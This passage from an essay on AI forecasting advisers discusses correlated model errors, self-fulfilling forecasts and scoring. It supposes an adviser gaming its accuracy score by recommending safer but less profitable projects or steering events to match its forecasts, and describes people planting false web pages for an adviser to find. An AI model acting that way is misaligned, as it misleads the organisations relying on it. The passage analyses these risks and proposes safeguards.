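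Switching to another developer's model may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the earlier formula for averaging, combining forecasts from three equally good forecasters whose errors are this correlated removes only about 15% of their squared error, compared with 53% if the correlation were 0.2.

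Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The correlation therefore exaggerates how much the models share misjudgments. But all three also overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which suggests a real common bias.

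Spiro found no clear sign that this bias had spread to people. Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions moved toward the models' answers after ChatGPT's launch, but no more than new evidence would explain. With so few questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and the data predate today's much heavier use of AI.

One safeguard is to have different models review one another's forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), reviewing one another's forecasts made three different models significantly more accurate but didn't help copies of the same model.

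### Planted pages and forecasts that affect the outcome

Someone who wants the company to build, or who has bet on the trade deal, could publish false reports for an adviser to find. New questions may be especially vulnerable because few other pages exist to contradict a fake one. Xu and colleagues note that restricting searches to vetted sources reduces the risk but can miss the latest news. They also warn that an adviser with permission to trade or place orders could turn a forecasting error directly into a costly action. Requiring a person to approve large or irreversible actions would limit the damage but make those actions somewhat slower.

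A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a widely used adviser gives a start-up a 30% chance of success, investors may leave, and the start-up may fail for lack of money. The forecast then looks accurate even if the company would have done well with funding. According to Xu and colleagues, existing tests don't yet establish how large such effects are.

Rejected projects also leave no outcome to score. If an adviser wrongly gives good factories a 30% chance of success and the company never builds them, nobody discovers the mistake. An organization that makes many small decisions could occasionally approve a randomly chosen project that the adviser opposes and compare the results with the adviser's forecasts. Random approval is harder to justify for a war or a merger.

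### Advisers that prefer predictable outcomes

The way an organization scores its adviser could distort the recommendations. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and an average profit of 10, while another has a 95% chance and an average profit of 4. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually get a much better Brier score on the second. If the organization rewards the adviser for accuracy only on projects it recommends, the adviser has an incentive to recommend the second, although the first is more profitable on average.

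The problem is worse if the adviser can influence events. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. For strategic advisers, this concern is so far theoretical. Organizations could reduce the incentive by having one system forecast a fixed list of questions for every option and a separate system, which isn't rewarded for the accuracy of those forecasts, make the recommendation.

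### Trust beyond the tested questions

A good record on elections could make people trust an adviser's forecasts about the next thirty years. Forethought warns that current models often don't recognize when a question is unfamiliar, and that base rates help least on many of the most important questions.

People can also use the lack of testing as an excuse to ignore a forecast they dislike. Alexander asked two systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centers. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement is putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the systems' expertise, but admitted that this looked bad. That judgment may well be right, since AI experts have sometimes forecast AI better than superforecasters have. But a user should decide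 which kinds of question to trust an adviser on before seeing its answers.

Forethought proposes that developers publish where their systems do well and badly, and that the tools warn users about weak areas. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators, including institutions with different political affiliations, check the systems so that people on every side have an evaluator they trust.

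Finnveden also argues that AI companies, governments and opposition parties should get powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so that they can keep one another in check. This could be difficult if accuracy depends on spending. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI takes over more research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools quickly. Richer organizations could then buy better forecasts and use them to outmaneuver everyone else.
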